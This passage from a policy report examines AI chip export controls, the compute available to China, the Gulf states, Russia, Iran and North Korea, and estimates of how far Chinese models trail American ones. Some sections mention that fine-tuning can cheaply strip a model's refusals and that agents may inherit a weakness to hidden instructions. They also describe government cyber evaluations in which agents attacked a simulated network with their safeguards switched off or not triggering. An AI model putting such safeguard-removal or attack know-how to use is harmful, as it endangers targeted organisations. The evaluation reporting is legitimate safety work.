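Zhipu's own statements support less than that. A news report quoted on the forum Hacker News paraphrases the company as saying it developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference", and commenters there argued over whether that included training. The instructions Zhipu published with *GLM-5* include a guide to running the model on Ascends. Digital Applied, a technology site, noted at the release that Zhipu had confirmed the model could run on Ascends but had not said which chips it was trained on. The commenters also mention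 Zhipu's announcement that it had trained a separate image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascends, so the company was willing to publicize training on Ascends when it had done it.

DeepSeek made a better documented claim on 1 December 2026, when it released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports. DeepSeek said Ascends already handle a large volume of its users' traffic but did not give the share. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, the 950DT typically began producing output in 277 milliseconds and then generated about 138 tokens a second.

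The speed of the first reply depends on reusing work from earlier requests. DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2 per cent of the average prompt, which left about 2,800 tokens to process. Agents benefit from this more than most software because each step of a task adds a little to a long record that the chip has already processed. The result is also what the hardware would suggest, since the 950DT and the B300 provide the same memory speed per dollar if they cost $20,000 and $40,000 respectively, as Epoch AI assumes.

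None of this shows that Ascends can pretrain a large model. But like the H20, they could generate attempts for reinforcement learning and leave a developer's better Nvidia chips free for updating the model.

The largest claim of training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question. The claim is plausible in terms of raw computing power. If the accelerators matched the 910C and ran at 40 per cent of their peak, they could do V4-Pro's pretraining in about a week. The hard part is keeping so many chips working together for long enough. Even if Meituan used the whole cluster at that rate for three months, the run would have used only about 12 per cent as much compute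 as GPT-6 Astra's.

Chinese chips have therefore probably trained some large models, but there is no public evidence of a frontier-scale run on them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western training chips for at least a few years, and will accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when they can't get Western ones.

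### Whether the controls speed up self-reliance

Critics say the controls give China the reason, the money and the customers to build its own chip industry, and will leave the United States with a competitor and no leverage. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links American restrictions to faster chip production in China.

A good deal of evidence supports this. China's state chip fund raised 344 billion yuan for its third round in 2024, more than in either earlier round. Huawei is almost guaranteed a home market, because officials steer companies towards Chinese chips for inference and the controls keep out the best foreign ones. Developers short of compute also have to find and report faults in Huawei's software, which a company with enough Nvidia chips wouldn't bother to do. In March 2026 the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a machine for bonding chips in stacks,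 and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require.

China was already trying to build its own chip industry before the export controls of October 2022. Its state chip fund began in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and the Made in China 2025 industrial plan, released in 2015, set targets for replacing foreign components. The fund's second round raised 204 billion yuan in 2019, 47 per cent more than the first. The third round, raised after the controls, was 69 per cent larger than the second. But the years just before 2022 don't show what China would have done without American pressure, because the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Only the fund's first round and the 2015 plan clearly came before American pressure on Huawei's chip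 supply.

Supporters also point out that China can want self-reliance without achieving it. Huawei shrank its processor and put slower memory in half of its 2026 chips, and both changes are consistent with the shortages that the controls cause. A company with access to TSMC and Korean memory would have had little reason to make either change.

The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different years. Controls can reduce output now and increase investment that raises it later, and total output alone cannot separate these effects. Comparing controlled tools with similar uncontrolled ones would give better evidence. If the controls speed up self-reliance, Chinese substitutes should be gaining fastest where foreign machines are hardest to buy. Lithography, the hardest case, counts against the critics so far. Huawei also plans to work around lithography in 2030 by stacking two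 layers of processor in each Ascend, using bonding machines that China can mostly still import. China is investing heavily in this foreign equipment, and its share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent by the fourth quarter.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's use of wafers for HBM to grow sixfold during 2026, to 30,000 a month, and to reach 100,000 a month in 2028. If CXMT beats that forecast without much foreign equipment, the critics will have a strong case. If Ascend output falls once the stockpile of foreign HBM is gone, the size of the fall will be the clearest measure yet of the memory controls' effect. The safety argument also depends on how soon Chinese production recovers. Faster self-reliance by 2035 would be a minor drawback of the controls if the dangerous period comes before 2031, but a major one if it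 comes later.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is trying to close the gaps between American and allied controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would require the government to seek matching controls from countries that make chipmaking equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. If a country had not agreed after 150 days, or 240 with a waiver, the government would have to impose the controls itself by claiming jurisdiction over machines that contain American technology. That version would cover every immersion deep ultraviolet machine, the kind SMIC depends on, not just the most advanced. It would also cut off Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and Chinese toolmakers by name or description.

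Its most immediate effect would come from a ban on servicing. American companies are already barred from servicing machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do so, with full-time staff on site. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could do the same work for a new employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace than the engineers, especially for lithography machines, which no Chinese company can yet match. For etching and deposition, ChinaTalk expects the ban to push factories towards Chinese tools, as critics who say controls encourage self-reliance would predict.

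Lawmakers scaled the bill back after allies and American technology companies objected. A version described in Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue and that the Dutch trade minister planned to lobby in Washington in the second week of December. The Dutch government holds that it should decide what Dutch companies export.

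House leaders included the bill in the defence bill they released on 8 December, although a senator had suggested that it might slip to 2027. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original but would still stop the use of American technology in several important tools that China can now buy. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was expected to pass it within days.

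A waiting period like the one in the April text would give Chinese factories several months to buy machines and parts. Chinese companies have made good use of such a period before. In the last months of 2024, they bought memory that Huawei was still using to build Ascends in 2026.

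## Beyond China: the Gulf states, Russia, Iran and North Korea

Huawei is keeping its Ascend chips for Chinese customers, so almost any other state that wants to train a large model needs chips the United States can control. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to set terms for all of these states at once with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration dropped the rule and made separate deals with a few rich buyers.

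### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips without a cap. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed under a presumption of denial. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, could buy chips up to a limit. India, Poland and the Gulf states were in this group.

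The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the limits as numbers of chips. The legal text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, gave them in total processing performance (TPP). Dividing the TPP limits by the H100's score of 15,832 gives nearly the same numbers of chips.

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100s | Time for a run of GPT-6 Astra's size |
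|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 47 years |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 19 months |
| One country that signed an agreement with the United States | 1,580 million | 100,000 | nearly ten months |
| One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | three months |

The caps alone would not have kept frontier-scale training out of the middle group, because an approved company's chips did not count towards its country's cap. The rule therefore also barred approved companies from training a controlled model outside the United States and the 18 allies, or renting chips for that purpose to customers based elsewhere, unless BIS gave permission. The companies could fine-tune such a model, using up to a quarter of the original training compute, and run it for customers. American companies with worldwide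 approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the allied group.

BIS controlled models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the developer published their parameters. Sending the parameters abroad required a licence, with a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the allied group. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained on American chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt. Each stronger open-weight release, including a Chinese one, would therefore have freed more American models from control.

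Approved data centres had to meet a long list of security conditions, which included vetting staff, keeping windows out of server areas, reporting their chips to BIS twice a year and having procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. They also had to limit how fast data could leave any system with access to a controlled model's parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could leak in six months at only about 43 kilobytes a second. None of the conditions required anyone to test how a model behaved. The preamble to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Federal Register, 2025) mentions AI agents, but the dangers it then describes come from people misusing AI for weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance.

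BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. In November 2026 BIS removed most of it, including the control on model parameters, according to Morrison Foerster.

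The law now restricts most of the middle group less than the rule would have. An Indian company with no parent in an arms-embargoed country can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for and Nvidia can supply. The Gulf states have needed licences since October 2023, so they had to negotiate.

### The Gulf: permission with conditions

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, land and energy, so chips are the main thing the United States can withhold from them. Two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, would lead the project with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus's first large cluster is the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for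 OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

The chips took longer to approve. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000. 35,000 GB300s are equivalent to roughly 87,500 H100s, which could complete a training run of GPT-6 Astra's size in about 11 months. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but export licences are confidential, so outsiders cannot read the terms.

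The terms of a later rule are public. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which took effect in July, three kinds of buyer in the UAE no longer need a licence for advanced chips:

- government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

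Anyone else in the country still needs a licence, and the exemption covers a shipment only if all its end users are on the list. Saudi Arabia received no such exemption.

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April date or reapply to keep their status. The rule does not define the phrase. The demand concerns who owns and controls the chips, and the United States can make it because G42 will want each new generation of them. G42 had already yielded to similar pressure, selling its Chinese investments and starting to replace Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

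The main worry about G42 was that it might serve Chinese customers. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that this was partly why G42's earlier licences caused arguments within the US government. A former Commerce official told her that the July rule ended that debate. But the rule kept separate restrictions on particular uses and users, and BIS added its remote-access control to these in November. G42 can therefore buy chips without a licence, but it should still need one for chips going into a data centre that rents more than about 758 H100s' worth of computing power to Chinese companies.

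The July rule does not address how anyone trains or tests an AI system. Its list of American companies does not follow the Future of Life Institute's safety grades either. The list includes xAI and Meta, which received low grades, and omits Anthropic, though Anthropic may not have asked to be on it. The Emirati armed forces can buy chips to build military agents before BIS has any chance to ask what precautions they will take. BIS could have made outside testing a condition of access, because the Gulf buyers had few other suppliers. It will have another chance to set that condition for G42 in April.

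A state's access to chips may depend on more than its conduct. The July rule cites the UAE's help against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

Construction lags behind the announcements. In December 2026 Khazna, a G42 company, said it had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts and that they were entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal use (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) also reports that the two buildings are complete. The 200 megawatts are 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity. The buildings could hold about 143,000 H100s, and Blackwells would provide more computing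 power from the same electricity, but the finished buildings may not contain any chips yet.

In Saudi Arabia, Humain and Nvidia plan to install about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity, starting in the last quarter of 2026. An unnamed American customer will have 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In both countries, American companies will use much of the new capacity. They may train agents there without giving the host governments the ability to train their own.

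The UAE had some of that ability before these deals. In 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon. Training the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took. The new chips would let the country attempt a training run a hundred times larger.

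War has made the Gulf a riskier place for AI data centres. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named the Stargate campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners are replacing the single campus with smaller sites, some underground, and putting the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the plan. Foreign inspectors would find such a network harder to check than one large campus.

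### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The chip controls changed little for Russia, Iran and North Korea, because older sanctions already covered them. The United States had embargoed Iran and North Korea for decades, and it restricted chip sales to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The relaxed H200 policy of January 2026 does not apply to any of the three.

Russia has the strongest AI industry of the three. In 2021, when Yandex, its largest technology company, could still buy Nvidia's best chips legally, it built three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 A100s. Together they do as much arithmetic as 1,200 H100s. They could pretrain a model the size of V3 in less than three months, but one the size of GPT-6 Astra would take them 67 years. The Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 A100s before it lost access to them. Yandex had far fewer even though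 both companies could buy freely, which suggests that Russia's AI industry was already held back by a lack of money or ambition before it lost access to chips.

Sanctions then led TSMC to stop making processors for Russian designers, and Russia's own factories work at around 90 nanometres, decades behind the leading edge. Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country in 2022. Yandex's foreign parent sold the Russian business in 2024 and became Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out Nvidia chips, so some of the people who might have built AI clusters in Russia are doing that work abroad.

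Chips still reach Russia. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers there in five months, for about $300 million. If each server held eight H100s, the shipments contained almost 8,900 chips, which could complete a training run of V3's size in 11 days or one of GPT-6 Astra's size in nine years. Russian developers can also train large models. In November 2025 Sberbank released GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, which has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active, and said it had trained the model from scratch. The model is close to V3 in size and came out nearly a year later. Russia can therefore train agents, but there is no public evidence that it could train one at the frontier.

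Evidence about Iran is thinner. One of its better-known models, Dorna, is a Persian version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. Even without chip controls, Iran would struggle to build a cluster of 100,000 H100s. It has capable engineers, but many emigrate. The cluster would need about 140 megawatts of uninterrupted power, and Iran had regular blackouts even before the war of 2026. American or Israeli aircraft could also strike the buildings that housed it.

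North Korea has stolen large sums of money but lacks almost everything else it would need to train agentic AI. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough to buy 44,000 H100 chips at their launch price. Money alone would not give it a reliable power supply or engineers who had run a large cluster. Its researchers have published work on machine learning, including war games, but it is not publicly known to have built a large language model. It uses other countries' models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities.

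A shortage of chips may be what keeps Russia from training much larger models, if its government is willing to pay for them. Iran and North Korea also face other obstacles, and access to chips alone would probably not enable either to train a frontier agent within a few years.

### Adapting a model that someone else trained

Russia, Iran and North Korea can all download open-weight models, and one smuggled server is enough to run a capable agent. Zhipu's agent model GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, which take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each, and a server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory.

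Adapting a model takes more work than running it, but a common shortcut keeps the cost down. In low-rank adaptation, the developer leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them:

new table = W + B × A

Here *W* is one of the model's large tables of parameters, and *B* and *A* are two thin ones. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If *B* is 16 columns wide and *A* is 16 rows high, together they contain 160,000, or 0.6 per cent as many. Training takes far less memory because the chip only has to track changes to the small tables. At four bits per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model shrinks to 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card.

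Long agent tasks need more memory than such a card has, but not a large cluster. Suppose a ministry collects 10,000 worked examples of 45,000 tokens each, the average length its developers used for Agents-A1. One pass over them with a model that uses all 35 billion parameters takes, by the rule C ≈ 6ND:

6 × (35 × 10⁹) × (450 × 10⁶) ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A server with eight H100s could do that in about eight hours at 40 per cent of its peak speed, or perhaps a few days in practice. Large-scale reinforcement learning is harder, because the 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek used for R1 would take the same server two years. The chips in the Indian shipment to Russia, though, could have done the work in a day.

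Richer developers also build on other developers' models. Yandex initialized YandexGPT 5 Pro with the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 built their reasoning model K2 Think on the same Qwen family. If a company with thousands of chips prefers to start from an existing model, a state with a few dozen has little reason to pretrain its own.

The controls therefore limit these states' ability to train a frontier agent but hardly affect their ability to obtain a good one. This is a problem for the safety argument, because a state can be careless with an agent it did not train. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals, and an agent built on a DeepSeek model may inherit the vulnerability to hidden instructions that American testers measured in 2025. A chip shortage still limits how many copies of an agent such a state can run at once, which matters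 more for a large cyber campaign than for a single attack.

American controls may still affect these states indirectly. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so if the controls delay Chinese developers, they also delay anyone who waits for a Chinese release. These states would be affected more if the Chinese government or the developers themselves decided to stop releasing model weights. Russia could then train its own models at about the scale of DeepSeek-V3, while Iran and North Korea would have to keep using the models they had already downloaded or get access to newer ones by fraud or theft.

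## How far Chinese models trail, and how much the chip gap explains

Anyone who relies on Chinese open-weight models is at least as far behind the United States as the companies that release them. Estimates in 2026 of how far those companies trail ranged from a couple of weeks to about a year, mainly because analysts used different tests. Judging how much of the gap comes from a lack of chips requires a rough estimate of China's compute.

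### China's compute

IFP put the compute available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The separate estimates for each source give a rough breakdown of that total:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's chips made in 2025 and 2026 | up to 1.5 million |
| Smuggled chips, from the 1.5 gigawatts that Nanos and colleagues report | about 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | about 1.0 million |
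| H200s sold under licence | about 40,000 |
| Remainder | about 1.0 million |

The remainder is probably a mix of chips that Nvidia sold legally before each ban and chips from Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors. The estimate of its size relies on several analysts' figures, so it could easily be off by half a million.

Smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of Chinese compute, which is also Grunewald's estimate. If the United States cut off both and China could not replace them, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would nearly double. Rhodium Group reached a similar result in December 2026. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, and projected the gap under two policies. Under strict enforcement, the US government stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Under a transactional policy,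 Chinese companies may keep renting American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement has a large effect in 2030 only if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly. If strict enforcement also pushed China from slow growth to fast growth, as critics of the controls expect, the gap would be fivefold under either policy. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing.

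The American figure in the ratio counts chips by location, so it leaves out data centres that American companies run abroad, while the Chinese figure counts chips by user. The ratio also doesn't show how much compute any single developer has, which matters more for a training run.

### Turning test scores into months

Most published figures for the lag are backward-looking, meaning they measure the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so it requires a forecast.

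The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates, combines many tests into one scale. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability, and each test a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Each test's slope measures how sharply it separates models of similar ability. Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, it can compare models that took different tests. But a single number for ability hides the difference between a model that is good at coding and one that is good at mathematics.

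On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. American models still led in 2025, when RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that China would draw level. In a newer comparison by Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

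The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on the index. The American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace eight points take about seven months. The leaders must therefore have gained the last eight points unusually fast. A follower improving at the older pace would need seven months to make the same gain, so a follower can take much longer to reach the leaders' current level than the leaders took to get there from the follower's level.

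For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, two ways of measuring the lag give very different results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives K3 a preliminary index score of 155.5, with a 90 per cent range from 153.9 to 158.2. That puts it level with American models released 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored about 161. On the trend at the time, a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. The 11-month figure depends on a straight-line forecast and on a score that scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's own version of the index.

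### Had China already caught up?

By contrast, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models at building web pages. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. Earlier in the year, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Caixin Global (2026) put the gap at 2.7 per cent.

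Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Most voters can tell whether a web page looks good but not whether an agent has found the right bug in a large program. Questions that every leading model can answer also hide the differences between the models.

The choice of tests also favoured K3. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. As scaling01 points out, none of the 35 covered hacking, biology or very long documents, and few tested mathematics. K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. But on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

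Developers can train on problems that resemble a public benchmark, and the score then overstates how well the model handles new problems. Leech suggests that Chinese models may generalise less well to unseen tasks, citing Yi, a Chinese model whose score fell on fresh questions. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice. He estimated that it was at least four months behind the frontier and probably six, with the larger deficit in pretraining.

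CAISI (2026), the US testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026, whereas DeepSeek had estimated three to six months for its reasoning. CAISI keeps some of its tests private, so developers cannot practise on them. A commenter in the discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested that DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public benchmarks, or that the US government may be reporting that American models do best on tests only it can run. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the private tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed.

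American companies also use their models before releasing them, so a lag measured between release dates is too short. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Chinese companies delay releasing finished models too, so the correction should be the difference between the two countries' delays. scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in the United States adds about a month.

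| Estimate | Chinese models compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | leading Chinese models | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| scaling01 with Artificial Analysis's index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 with Epoch AI's index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 backward, about 11 forward |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | at least 4, probably 6 |

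*Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot has since released, matched a closed American model within 93 days. That model was not necessarily the best at the time, and K3.1 Pro is still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis's index. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a forecast that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, the state of Chinese chips and the American campaign against distillation. That would be only slightly longer than the lag CAISI found for V4, but it would undo the progress K3 seemed to represent.

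### How far behind on agent tasks

An agent has to get many steps right in a row, so a small difference in reliability can make a large difference in what it finishes. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". It estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

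METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the figure measures how difficult a task is for people. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less time, and its horizon doesn't show how long it can safely run alone. The tasks are also tidier than most real jobs. By May 2026, the leading models were so capable that METR called any result above 16 hours on its existing tasks unreliable.

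METR has tested few Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models from the middle of that year could do about as much on their own as leading American models from late 2024, a lag of somewhat more than half a year. Its list of updates up to May 2026 contains no Chinese model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, so the best-known measure of agents doesn't show how far behind K3 was.

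It does help to show what a lag in months means. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A model nine months behind can then handle tasks shorter by a factor of:

2^(9 ÷ 3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

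| Lag | Tasks are shorter by a factor of | Time horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.3 | 20 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 5.8 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |

In METR's original 2025 study, the length of tasks that AI agents could complete doubled only every seven months. At that rate, a model nine months behind could complete tasks 2.4 times shorter than the leader's. Mowshowitz was referring to the faster pace since then when he wrote of K3 that the months "are denser now". At a faster pace, Chinese developers could halve their lag in months and still be as far behind in the work their agents can do.

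The best direct comparison on a long task comes from hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), agents attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. An earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven of ten.

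The network had no defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers did not give K3's lag in months, and they based their overall rating of its hacking skill on a single benchmark. An earlier analysis by the British institute, described by The Decoder, put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

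A less reliable agent can compensate by trying again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At K3's success rate of one in ten, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, about what the best American models achieve in a single attempt. A LessWrong commenter, louismegatron, used this formula to argue that earlier Chinese models could match American time horizons by running twice, and still cost less.

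But attempts at the same task are not really independent. METR found that on tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third and always failed on another third, and more attempts would not help with the tasks it always failed. K3 appears to have a similar limit. On a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. Repeated attempts also take more chips, and in a real attack each failure may alert the victim.

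### What the compute gap alone would predict

Suppose a Chinese developer has a sixth of its American rival's compute, and the only way it can catch up is through better training methods. If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, it can match today's American model once they have improved sixfold:

lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(*g*)

A common estimate for *g* is 3. The formula then gives ln 6 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.63 years, or about 20 months. Epoch AI and CAISI measured a lag less than half as long.

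A newer estimate suggests faster progress. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold gap gives a lag of just over eight months. This would fit the observations well, but Epoch AI measured the cost of running models. Some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, and the compute needed for training may not have fallen as fast.

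CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro trails the American frontier by eight months, which puts it level with the frontier of August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly seven times V4-Pro's pretraining compute, though it labels this figure speculative. To close that gap in eight months through better methods alone, developers would have had to make training about 18 times more compute-efficient per year. Nobody has measured gains that fast in training, so better methods probably don't fully explain V4-Pro's performance.

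Some of that help comes from the leaders, since followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs and avoid repeating many of their failed experiments. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore divide Chinese AI ability into a home-grown part and a part that comes from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation. *America First*, an essay on K3, quotes Leech's rough division of this kind but expresses doubt that anyone can measure the shares.

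Compute is also a loose guide to ability even where nobody restricts it, as Epoch AI's data on individual models show:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

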